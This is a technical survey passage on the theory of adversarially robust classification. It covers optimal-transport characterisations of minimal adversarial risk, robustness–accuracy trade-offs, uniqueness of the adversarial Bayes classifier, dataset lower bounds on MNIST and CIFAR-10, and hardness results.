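For two labels, the pairing is a case of a general theorem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another. As stated in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025), the minimal adversarial risk equals the highest minimal clean risk that an adversary can force by moving each class's inputs by at most γ. Here the adversary moves [1 − 2γ, 1] to the right by γ and [1, 1 + 2γ] to the left by γ. The two classes then cover [1 − γ, 1 + γ] with equal density.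 Any classifier errs on half of the data there, which has probability 2γ.

For other distributions, the minimal adversarial risk equals the minimal clean risk. If the second interval starts at 1.3 instead of 1 and γ is below 0.15, a threshold at 1.15 has an adversarial risk of 0. The two minimal risks can also be equal when the classes overlap. If label 0 has probability 0.7 at every input, a constant classifier that predicts 0 has a clean and an adversarial risk of 0.3. No classifier has a lower clean risk, so the gap is 0 at every budget.

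### How fast the cost grows with the budget

For more general distributions, an inequality replaces the exact value. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study two labels and L_2 balls. They take a classifier's adversarial risk minus the minimal clean risk and compare it with the sum of two terms:

- the classifier's excess clean risk, meaning its clean risk minus the minimal one, and
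- the probability that an input has a point with a different predicted label within the budget.

The difference is at most this sum and at least half of it. Minimising over classifiers shows that the gap between the minimal adversarial risk and the minimal clean risk is, up to a factor of 2, the smallest value of the sum. A classifier must either make errors on clean data or keep a boundary that the adversary can exploit.

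Zhang, Peng and Yang also calculate how large the cost can be in the worst case. Their answer depends on two properties of the distribution. The smoothness β describes how quickly the conditional probability of a label can change in its least smooth direction. With β = 1, for instance, it changes at most in proportion to the distance. The exponent α describes how rare uncertain inputs are: the probability that the conditional probability lies within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α. When αβ is below 1, the worst-case cost is of order

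γ^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

When αβ is above 1, it is of order γ, as in the interval example. When αβ = 1, it is of order γ if β is at most 1, and larger by a logarithmic factor if β exceeds 1.

The proof uses distributions in which the more probable label alternates along a line. Suppose it changes at scale h, so that the conditional probability rises above and falls below 1/2 by about h^β. Ignoring one such change adds about h^(β+1) to a classifier's clean risk, while following it adds about γ to its adversarial risk because inputs near the new boundary become vulnerable. These increases are equal when h = γ^(1/(β+1)), and the limit on uncertain inputs allows about h^(αβ−1) such changes. With β = 1, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.0001, the scale is 0.01, there are about 10 changes, and the total increase in risk is 0.001 up to constants, ten times γ.

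### Does a best robust classifier exist?

It is not obvious that any classifier reaches the minimal adversarial risk. Frank (2024) explains in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that an optimum is hard to find because this risk cannot be minimised one input at a time.

*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general sufficient conditions for an adversarial Bayes classifier to exist. It corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the conference version, one of which concerned measurability. Part of the difficulty comes from the closed ball. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) uses open balls, which exclude the points at distance exactly γ, because the set of vulnerable inputs is then always measurable in the standard sense.

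For more than two labels, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, proved that Borel measurable robust classifiers exist in three models of the problem. This also strengthened the theory for two labels, where earlier proofs had found optima only in a larger class of measurable functions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) allows a classifier to output probabilities instead of a single label. It notes that with two labels, some optimal classifier always gives one label at each input, but in its three-label example a robust classifier gives each label probability 1/3 at a point where three balls meet.

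### When is the optimum unique?

Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, remark that uniqueness cannot be expected in general. In the interval example, a classifier that switches at 1 + s, with s between −γ and γ, is wrong under attack on a stretch of length γ − s of label 0 and a stretch of length γ + s of label 1. These lengths add up to 2γ for every s, so every such threshold reaches the minimal adversarial risk γ. The clean risk is |s|/2, which is 0 only for the threshold at 1.

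Two classifiers that disagree with probability zero have the same clean risk, so theorists treat them as the same on clean data. Their adversarial risks can still differ. Suppose single points have probability zero and we change a constant classifier's prediction at one point. Its clean risk stays the same, but every correctly labelled example within γ of that point becomes an error under the adversarial loss.

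Frank's 2026 paper in the *SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science* proposes a replacement notion of uniqueness for classification with two labels. It represents a classifier by the set of inputs labeled positive. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A and B are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains A ∩ B and lies within A ∪ B is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. The optimum is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

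In the interval example, the optimum is not unique. For s > 0, a third classifier lies between the ones with thresholds at 1 and 1 + s. It predicts label 1 just above 1, label 0 from there up to 1 + s, and label 1 beyond. Under attack, it errs on a stretch of length γ where the label is 0 and a stretch of length γ + s where the label is 1, so its adversarial risk is γ + s/2, which is above the minimum.

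Another of Frank's distributions has a unique optimum in this sense, even though many classifiers reach it. Negative inputs have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and positive inputs have density 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1]. At γ = 0.15, labelling everything positive is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 0.1, the total probability of the negative class. A classifier can also label any part of [−0.1, 0.1] negative without changing this risk, because the positive examples are too far away to be affected and every negative example remains within 0.15 of a positive prediction. The clean risk falls from 0.10 if the whole interval is labelled positive to 0.06 if it is all labelled negative, so a user who also cares about clean accuracy should choose the all-negative labelling of the interval.

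If the data have a density, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when it meets Frank's criterion: all adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same adversarial error on the negative class, or all have the same adversarial error on the positive class. In the interval example, moving the threshold shifts errors from one class to the other. Uniqueness also matters for training. If the data have a density, a convex surrogate that is consistent on clean data is consistent with ℓ_γ for a given distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

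In one dimension, Frank's results give a procedure for finding every optimum. Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of the negative and positive inputs, each weighted by how common its class is. Suppose a classifier switches from negative to positive at a. Moving a slightly to the right exposes positive examples near a + γ and protects negative examples near a − γ. At an optimum the two effects cancel, so, where the densities are continuous,

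p₁(a + γ) = p₀(a − γ).

At γ = 0 this is the usual condition that the two densities are equal at the boundary. Switches from positive to negative satisfy the mirrored equation. Frank proves that every optimum is equivalent, up to degeneracy, to one whose positive and negative regions are intervals longer than 2γ. We can therefore find the minimal risk by listing the solutions, forming the possible classifiers, and comparing their risks.

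### When the robust optimum gives up clean accuracy

A positive gap does not by itself mean that robust classifiers are less accurate on clean data. In the interval example, the gap is γ, but the threshold at 1 minimises both risks, so minimising the adversarial risk does not require giving up clean accuracy.

Frank's first example behaves this way up to a certain budget. Two equally common labels have normally distributed inputs on a line, with the same variance and different means, say −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1. The threshold at 0 minimizes both the clean risk, which is 0.159, and the adversarial risk at γ = 0.5, which is 0.309. Once γ exceeds 1, half the distance between the means, only the constant classifiers minimize the adversarial risk, so the clean risk of the robust optimum jumps from 0.159 to 0.5.

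If the two normal distributions have the same mean but different spreads, the best classifier changes with every increase in the budget. Suppose the positive inputs have standard deviation 1, the negative inputs have standard deviation 2, and the labels are equally common. The best classifier then predicts "positive" between −b and b. The minimal clean risk is 0.339. Frank's formula for b gives the values below.

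| Budget γ | Optimal b | Minimal adversarial risk minus minimal clean risk | Extra clean risk of the robust optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 0.015 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.116 | 0.051 |

When the budget rises fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.2, the gap grows about fourfold, but the extra clean risk grows sixteenfold. The robust optimum therefore loses very little clean accuracy at small budgets but a good deal at large ones.

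The best-known example of a severe trade-off is an older one, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses a distribution with labels +1 and −1 in which the first feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of d further features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of m times the label, where m is small. One such feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but their average is very reliable when d is large. With d = 10,000 and m = 0.03, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time.

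An L_∞ adversary with budget 2m = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which gives these features the distribution of the other class. After this attack, the first feature disagrees with the weak ones in 95 per cent of cases, and the first feature is right. In clean data they disagree in about 5 per cent of cases, and the weak features are right. A classifier cannot distinguish these two cases, so trusting the first feature when they disagree raises accuracy under attack by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as much as it raises the clean error. This gives the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. For example, a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack.

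By the theorem, a classifier with clean error δ has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ, and this accuracy also cannot exceed its clean accuracy, 1 − δ. These limits are equal at δ = 0.05, so the best possible accuracy under attack is 95 per cent and the minimal adversarial risk is 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches this optimum for any attack budget below 1. Every optimal classifier has a clean error of exactly 0.05, so they all lose the same clean accuracy.

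The result requires a budget that is large compared with m. The table shows how accurate two simple classifiers are under attack, again with d = 10,000 and m = 0.03.

| Budget γ | Average of weak features | First feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

At γ = 0.01, the average of the weak features is the better classifier on both clean and attacked data. The conflict appears only when the adversary can move the weak features by a substantial part of the distance between the classes.

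Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study how the optimum over all measurable classifiers behaves as the budget becomes small, in the case of two labels. They cite Nakkiran, who proved a trade-off for linear classifiers on a particular problem and attributed it to an overly simple hypothesis set. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, so a richer hypothesis set would not remove the trade-off in their example, although Morris, Murray and Stinson describe it as a result about linear classifiers too.

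Their theorem, published in October 2026, bounds the distance between the positive regions of the robust optimum and the clean optimum within any bounded part of the input space. The distance is at most a constant times γ if the clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √γ if it may have corners. The main assumptions are that the densities are continuous and that their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the clean boundary. The earlier bound, from Morris and Murray, was of order γ^(1/(d+2)) for inputs of dimension d. With d = 100 and γ = 0.0001, the earlier bound is about 0.91 and √γ is 0.01, ignoring constants.

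Corners have a larger effect because the robust optimum rounds them off. Morris and Murray write the adversarial risk as the clean risk plus γ times a weighted length of the boundary. Rounding a corner at scale r shortens the boundary and reduces the second term by an amount of order γr. The newly mislabelled area is of order r², and the two densities differ there by about r, so the clean risk rises by about r³. The reduction and the increase balance when r is about √γ. Morris and colleagues present this calculation as a heuristic argument that the √γ bound is the best possible.

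The theorem's assumptions also limit the extra clean risk within a bounded region. If the boundary moves by at most D, the two classifiers disagree only in a strip whose volume is of order D, and in that strip the densities differ by at most a constant times D. The extra clean risk is therefore at most of order D², or γ² for smooth boundaries and γ for boundaries with corners. The sixteenfold increase in the normal example fits the smooth case.

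These rates are consistent with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because its first feature takes only two values, so the distribution has no density and the theorem does not apply. The theorem's constants also depend on the distribution and, in the smooth case, grow in proportion to the dimension, while the budget that does harm in the example shrinks as the dimension rises. A budget that is small for each pixel may therefore be too large for the rates to guarantee much. For three or more labels, where several regions can meet at a point, Morris and colleagues leave the corresponding estimate to future work.

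## Computation on datasets: the lowest error any classifier can reach

The exact calculations above start from a formula for the data distribution. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, but a computer can find the minimal adversarial risk of a finite dataset by treating the dataset as the distribution, with probability 1/n on each of its n examples. This minimum is a lower bound on the adversarial error of every classifier on those examples, whatever its architecture or training method.

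### Two labels: conflicts and matchings

Two examples with different labels conflict if the balls around them overlap. As with the two touching intervals, no classifier can get both examples right under attack. Under an L_p norm, the balls overlap exactly when the examples are at most 2γ apart, because their midpoint then lies in both balls. If two images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so does their midpoint, so restricting the adversary to valid images doesn't change which examples conflict.

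Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this observation to calculate the minimal adversarial risk exactly for two equally common labels. A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no example belongs to more than one pair. Every classifier makes at least one error on each pair in a matching, so if the largest matching has m pairs, every classifier makes at least m errors. By the König–Egerváry theorem for bipartite graphs, it is also possible to remove m examples so that no conflict remains. A classifier can ignore those m examples and predict the right label throughout the balls around all the others, so the minimal adversarial risk is exactly m/n.

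For example, suppose three examples with label 0 lie at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a line, and three with label 1 lie at 0.4, 0.55 and 0.65. At γ = 0.1, the only conflicts are between the example at 0.5 and each of the three examples with label 1. The largest matching therefore has one pair, and the minimal risk is 1/6. Predicting label 1 between 0.25 and 0.775 and label 0 elsewhere achieves this risk. At γ = 0.16, the example at 0.1 also conflicts with the one at 0.4, and the example at 0.9 with the one at 0.65. The six examples can now be split into three conflicting pairs, so the minimal risk rises to 1/2.

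*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives a related formula and also computes the best attack through a matching. Because this attack does not depend on the classifier, the paper concludes that practitioners should train normally on data perturbed by the attack instead of doing adversarial training. However, the attack is the best one against an ideal classifier, and a trained network may fail at inputs where the ideal classifier would not. The matching does not identify those inputs.

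Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed the distance between the images in each of the four million cross-class pairs, marked the pairs at most 2γ apart, and found the largest matching with a standard solver. For comparison, they trained networks on perturbed images (adversarial training) and attacked the networks with projected gradient descent.

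Under L_2, the networks' error exceeded the lower bound, and the difference grew with the budget. Training no longer converged beyond γ = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The mismatch was largest on CIFAR-10. Its two classes lie further apart than those of the other datasets, so the bound reaches 1/2 only at a much larger budget, yet training failed at the smallest budget. An attack can miss errors, so the true difference is at least as large as the measured one.

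Under L_∞ the bound gave little information. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it was 0 at nearly every budget and reached 1/2 at γ = 0.5, where a uniformly grey image lies in the ball around every image. For CIFAR-10 it was positive only above γ = 0.2, while the defences of the time worked only up to about 0.1. The bound cannot explain why networks fail at budgets where it is 0.

### More than two labels: the conflict hypergraph

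Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…*, extended the calculation to any number of labels. They allow randomised classifiers, which give each label a probability at every input and draw the prediction from those probabilities. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, so it moves an example v to the input in its ball where the true label has the lowest probability, q_v. The expected error on v is then 1 − q_v. For a deterministic classifier, q_v is 0 or 1, and this error is the adversarial zero-one loss.

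With more than two labels, conflicts can involve more than two examples. A hyperedge is a set of examples with different labels whose balls all have an input in common. The conflict hypergraph has the examples as its vertices and includes every hyperedge, counting each single example as one. At a shared input, the label probabilities add up to at most 1, so the values q_v of the examples in a hyperedge do too.

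These constraints are also sufficient. Take any non-negative values q_v that satisfy them. At each input, give each label the highest q_v among the examples with that label whose balls contain the input. The examples that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to an arbitrary label. The resulting classifier gets each example right under attack with probability at least q_v. The best accuracy under attack is therefore the value of a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist:

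maximise Σ p_v q_v subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1.

Here p_v is the probability of example v, and B is a matrix with a row for each hyperedge and a column for each example. An entry of B is 1 if the example belongs to the hyperedge and 0 otherwise. The minimal adversarial risk over randomised classifiers is 1 minus the programme's value.

### Three examples with three labels

Suppose three examples with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and each has probability 1/3. Under L_2, the balls of radius γ around any two examples overlap once γ ≥ 1/2, but all three balls share a point only once γ ≥ 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre.

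| Budget γ | Overlaps | Best randomised error | Best deterministic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | pairs only | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.577 or more | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When the balls overlap only in pairs, any two of the q_v add up to at most 1. Adding the three constraints shows that all three q_v add up to at most 3/2, so the accuracy is at most 1/2. A classifier reaches this by giving probability 1/2 to each of the two possible labels in every overlap. A deterministic classifier can get only one of the three examples right, because any two conflict. When all three balls share a point, the three q_v add up to at most 1, so the accuracy is at most 1/3, which a constant prediction achieves.

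If the examples have unequal probabilities, the best accuracy is the highest probability when all three share a point, and the larger of that probability and 1/2 when only pairs overlap. With probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the minimal risk is 0.6 with a shared point and 0.5 when only pairs overlap. With probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.4 in both cases, because always predicting the first example's label is optimal.

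In their discussion of the example, Dai and colleagues give these accuracies as the optimal loss, which contradicts their theorem. With probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their text would make the lowest possible loss 0.6, but a classifier that always predicts the most probable class has a loss of 0.4. The mistake doesn't show with equal probabilities and pairwise overlaps, because accuracy and error are then both 1/2.

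Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the attacker's strategy. It gives each hyperedge e a weight z_e and minimises the total weight, subject to the weights of the hyperedges containing each example v adding up to at least p_v. The attacker picks one shared input for each hyperedge and sends each example to the shared inputs of its hyperedges in proportion to these weights. At the shared input for e, each label has probability at most z_e, so the probability that an example lands there and is classified correctly is also at most z_e. In the pairs-only triangle, each pair gets weight 1/6. The attacker moves each example to one of its two overlaps with equal chance, so the classifier faces two equally likely labels and is right half the time.

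### Why randomising helps only with three or more labels

With two labels, every conflict joins an example of one label to an example of the other. A randomised classifier has q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for each of the m pairs in the largest matching, so its expected number of errors is at least m. The best deterministic classifier makes m errors, so randomising does not help. With three labels, conflicts can form a triangle. The largest matching in a triangle has one pair, but a deterministic classifier must make errors on at least two of the three examples.

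This also makes the deterministic problem harder to solve. The best deterministic classifier correctly classifies the most probable set of examples that contains no conflicting pair, and finding that set is NP-hard. The linear programme for randomised classifiers avoids this difficulty, although its list of hyperedges may be very long.

The pairs-only triangle cannot occur under L_∞. An L_∞ ball is a box, and two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every coordinate. If ranges on a line overlap in pairs, they all share a point, so the same holds for boxes. Randomising can still help. If five equally likely examples form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours, a deterministic classifier gets at most two of the five right, an error of 3/5, while a randomised one can get each right with probability 1/2, an error of 1/2.

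### The same quantity as a transport problem

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022), by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, independently derives the same quantity for both continuous and finite distributions. The attacker moves the probability mass of each class by a distance of at most γ. Let λ be the smallest distribution of mass that has at least as much mass in every region as each moved class. A classifier can be correct for only one label at each input, so the highest accuracy it can reach after the move is the total mass of λ. The attacker minimizes this total by moving mass from different classes to the same places. The minimal adversarial risk is 1 minus the smallest total mass of λ.

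The paper calls this a generalised barycenter problem because a barycenter in transport theory is a distribution that is as close as possible to several others at once. In the interval example, the moved classes coincide on a stretch where each has mass γ, so the covering mass is 1 − γ and the risk is γ, as before.

For a finite dataset, the transport problem becomes the attacker's linear programme. The attacker sorts the examples into groups whose members have different labels and fit into a common ball of radius γ, and minimises the total weight of the groups. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation* notes that merging examples of all classes wherever possible is not always the attacker's best strategy.

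*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six equally likely points and three labels. Three points form an inner triangle with side 1, and each has an outer partner about 2.02 away. For γ between 0.577 and 1.01, the attacker merges the inner triangle and leaves the outer points alone. This makes four groups, so the best accuracy is 4/6 and the risk is 1/3. For γ between 1.01 and 1.07, each inner point can also merge with its partner. The optimal attack then forms three pairs instead of merging the triangle, so the best accuracy falls to 3/6 and the risk rises to 1/2.

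### Making the programme small enough to solve

Ten labels with 100 images each have about 10²⁰ possible groups, so both research teams restrict the size of the groups, for example to pairs or to at most three examples. This removes constraints on the classifier, so the computed risk can only fall and is still a valid lower bound. Dai and colleagues interpret the restriction to groups of at most m examples as a game in which the classifier also receives a list of m labels that includes the true one. With m = 2, the list lets the classifier rule out one of three labels even when all three balls share a point.

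García Trillos and colleagues bound the error from truncation. If the optimal attack puts total weight W on groups of size k, limiting groups to size L changes the value by at most (k/L − 1) · W for those groups. The proof divides each large group's weight evenly among its subsets of size L. In the triangle with a common point, the optimal attack puts weight 1/3 on one group of three. Limiting groups to pairs can therefore change the value by at most (3/2 − 1) · 1/3 = 1/6, which equals the difference between the true risk of 2/3 and the truncated value of 1/2.

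Truncation underestimates the risk when the true risk is high. With groups of at most L examples, setting q_v = 1/L for every example satisfies every constraint, so the computed risk never exceeds 1 − 1/L. With pairs alone, the computed risk is at most 0.5, although the true risk can reach 0.9 with ten equally common labels.

The program must also find out which groups fit into a common ball. Under L_∞ it only has to compare ranges coordinate by coordinate. Under L_2 it needs the radius of the smallest ball containing the examples. If D is the matrix of their squared distances, and the centre of the sphere through all of them lies among them, the radius is

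r = 1/√(2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1),

where 1 is a vector of ones. For the equilateral triangle with side 1 the formula gives 0.577, as it should. The method needs only distances, so the number of pixels matters little once these are known.

Running times still grow quickly with the budget. For all CIFAR-10 training images at γ = 4, Dai and colleagues computed the bound from pairs in about three minutes and the bound from groups of up to three in almost three hours, but the computation for groups of up to four did not finish in a day. García Trillos and colleagues therefore also use the Sinkhorn method, which adds a smoothing term to the transport problem and solves it by repeatedly rescaling the weights until they match the data. It is faster at large budgets but gives a lower value than the exact programme unless the smoothing is very weak. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial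 Classification* (2024), by Penka, describes a method that avoids listing every group by keeping a small set and generating new candidates from it.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues computed the full three-label programme under L_2 for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. The table gives the lowest possible adversarial error on three sets of images.

| Budget γ | 1,000 training images per digit | All training images | 1,000 test images per digit |
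|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 | 0.0149 |
| 3 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 | 0.0773 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 | 0.2181 |
| 4 | 0.4083 | not computed | 0.3987 |

The bound is close to 0 up to a budget of about 2 and then climbs steeply. Distances between images explain where the climb begins. The average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class is 4.3 to 7.1, depending on the digit, so a typical image first conflicts with another at half that distance, a budget of about 2 to 3.5. For CIFAR-10 the average distances are 8.2 to 10.9, so conflicts typically start at about 4 to 5.5. On MNIST at γ = 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher minimal errors than any other pair of digits.

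For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues bounded the minimal error from below with truncated programmes and from above with a constructed classifier. To build the classifier, they put the examples in a random order, favouring those to which the pairs-only programme gives a high q_v, and kept each example that came before all the examples it conflicts with. No two kept examples conflict, so a deterministic classifier can get them all right. The two bounds are nearly equal at small budgets and begin to differ noticeably at about γ = 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Below these budgets, randomising the classifier can therefore reduce the error very little.

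Larger groups also had little effect on the bound. For CIFAR-10 at γ = 3, adding about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four to the programme left the bound unchanged. At small budgets, the optimal q_v are nearly the same with or without the groups of three. At larger budgets, many of the q_v are about 1/2, but few of those examples belong to a triangle with a common point, so the extra constraints still change the bound only slightly. In the three-label experiments, the bounds from pairs and from triples differed only once the error exceeded 0.4.

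García Trillos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 100 images from each of the ten classes, under both L_2 and L_∞. Their bounds from pairs and from groups of up to three were nearly identical when the risk was below 0.3. They also solved the full programme for four classes with 50 images each. Using pairs alone gave the same value in almost every case with a risk of up to 0.3, but a lower value above that, especially under L_∞. This fits the geometry of L_∞ boxes, where every triangle of conflicts has a common point. Leaving out the groups of three therefore always discards a constraint that the pairs do not imply. García Trillos and colleagues consider the high-risk range unimportant in practice, because a risk of 0.2 already suggests training with a smaller budget.

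Dai and colleagues also compared the bounds with networks they had trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. On three CIFAR-10 classes (plane, bird and ship), the networks' error under attack stayed near 0.6 or above at a budget where the optimum is close to 0. Random guessing among three classes gives 0.67. The difference was much larger than in earlier two-class comparisons. Networks with certified guarantees, whose error rates include every example the guarantee does not cover, also fall far short:

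| Dataset | Budget γ (L_2) | Best certified error in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Dai and colleagues give the lower bound as 0 in all four cases. For MNIST at γ = 2 this must be rounded, because their calculation for three digits gives 0.0045 on the training images, and those errors remain when the other seven digits are added. The correction is tiny compared with an error of 0.44.

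### Bounds for cross-entropy

Most networks train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the classifier gives to the true label, so a bound on the zero-one error is of little use for judging how low their training loss could go. Bhagoji and others computed cross-entropy bounds for two labels in a 2021 paper. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, October 2025) extended the method to any number of labels and to many other losses.

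For cross-entropy, the programme minimises −Σ p_v ln q_v under the same constraints, Bq ≤ 1, with every q_v positive. Giving up an example (q_v = 0) would make the loss infinite, so the optimal classifier always hedges between conflicting examples. If two equally likely examples conflict, both q = (1, 0) and q = (1/2, 1/2) are optimal for the zero-one loss, but only (1/2, 1/2) is optimal for cross-entropy, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the transport form, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, replaces the strict requirement that λ cover every class.

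The paper also studies a family of losses with a parameter α that runs from the zero-one loss at α = 0 to cross-entropy at α = 1. At any budget the minimal risk rises with α, so a lower bound for the zero-one loss also holds for cross-entropy but can be far below the true minimum. The table shows the minimal risk once the budget is large enough to make equally common labels indistinguishable.

| Number of labels | Zero-one (α = 0) | α = 0.75 | Cross-entropy (α = 1) |
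|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

García Trillos and García Trillos computed how the lowest error grows with the budget, from zero to full confusion, for two small datasets. One has three labels with 20 random points each in the plane, and the other has 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. On MNIST, limiting the groups to pairs instead of up to three examples made little difference at small budgets. Under L_∞ the curves rise in steps, because the distances between images cluster around certain values. The solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large L_∞ budgets. There they suggest using a loss with α below 1, which gives a higher valid bound than the zero-one loss. The MNIST experiment used only 200 images, so it mainly demonstrates the method and is weak evidence about the lowest error possible on MNIST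 as a whole.

### From the dataset to a trained network

A computed bound is exact for its dataset but not for the distribution the images came from. If the inputs have a density and the labels are coin flips unrelated to them, every classifier has a risk of at least 1/2 on new examples. But the computed minimum on any finite sample is 0 when γ is less than half the smallest distance between two examples, because the balls of radius γ around the examples don't overlap and a classifier can memorise a label for each one. A bound of 0 on CIFAR-10 therefore does not prove that a robust classifier for new photographs exists.

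The minimum error computed on a sample is, on average over samples, no higher than the distribution's minimal risk, because the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on it as the best classifier for the distribution. The MNIST table fits this pattern. At γ = 3, the bound rises from 0.0877 with 1,000 training images per digit to 0.1098 with all of them, because a larger sample contains closer neighbours. The sample-size theorems cover how fast such estimates converge.

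The bound also covers all classifiers, including ones that no network could represent or that training would never find. The optimal classifier is a lookup table that compares each input with every stored example. García Trillos and colleagues suggest that this matters less for networks with billions of parameters, which may come close to representing any classifier. Dai and colleagues suggest that limited networks and poor optimisation may both have contributed to the large difference they found, and they tested a simple remedy in each of two experiments. Larger networks reduced the training error on three CIFAR-10 classes at γ = 1 but generally not at larger budgets. Dropping the training examples that even the optimal classifier gets wrong made the result worse, raising the error at γ = 3 from 0.57 to 0.64. Neither experiment shows which cause is responsible, since a network might be able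 to represent a much better classifier that gradient descent on a surrogate loss does not reach.

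## Impossibility proofs: hardness and the failure of convex surrogates

Trained networks have a much higher adversarial error than the best possible classifier for the same data, and the computed bounds do not explain why. Impossibility proofs identify two obstacles. For some hypothesis sets, no fast algorithm can minimise the adversarial loss itself. A classifier can also come arbitrarily close to minimising a common surrogate loss while its adversarial risk stays far above the minimum.

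### Minimising the adversarial loss directly

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies two-label classifiers that predict the sign of a polynomial of degree 2, such as x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + x₂ − 1. Without an adversary, these classifiers are easy to learn if one of them labels every example correctly. The polynomial's value at each example is linear in its coefficients, so a linear programme can find suitable coefficients.

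Under L_∞ perturbations the same task becomes hard. The result assumes that NP ≠ RP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe. Under this assumption, for any budget and any error level ε below 1/4, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from a sample which of two situations holds:

- some degree-2 classifier has adversarial risk 0, or
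- every degree-2 classifier has an adversarial risk above ε.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of maximising q(x) = Σ a_ij x_i x_j when every x_i is +1 or −1. Let M be the maximum, and consider the classifier that predicts the sign of q(x) − z, where z is an extra input coordinate. At the input x = 0, z = 2γ, it predicts "negative". An adversary with budget γ can lower z to γ and set each x_i to +γ or −γ, which raises q(x) to at most γ²M. The prediction stays negative exactly when γ²M < γ, or M < 1/γ. Checking the classifier's robustness at this one input therefore determines whether M is below a threshold set by the choice of γ.

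This shows only that checking a given classifier's robustness is hard. A learner given that single example could choose a constant classifier instead. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan therefore add about n² labelled examples, where n is the number of variables. Any degree-2 classifier that labels all of them correctly must have coefficients close to those of q(x) − z, so the learner cannot avoid the hard problem.

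A learner can avoid much of the difficulty by accepting a smaller budget. If some degree-2 classifier has adversarial risk 0 at budget γ, a polynomial-time algorithm finds one with low adversarial risk at a budget smaller by a factor of order √(log n). For n = 10,000, that factor is about 3, up to a constant. The paper also shows that some loss in the budget is unavoidable.

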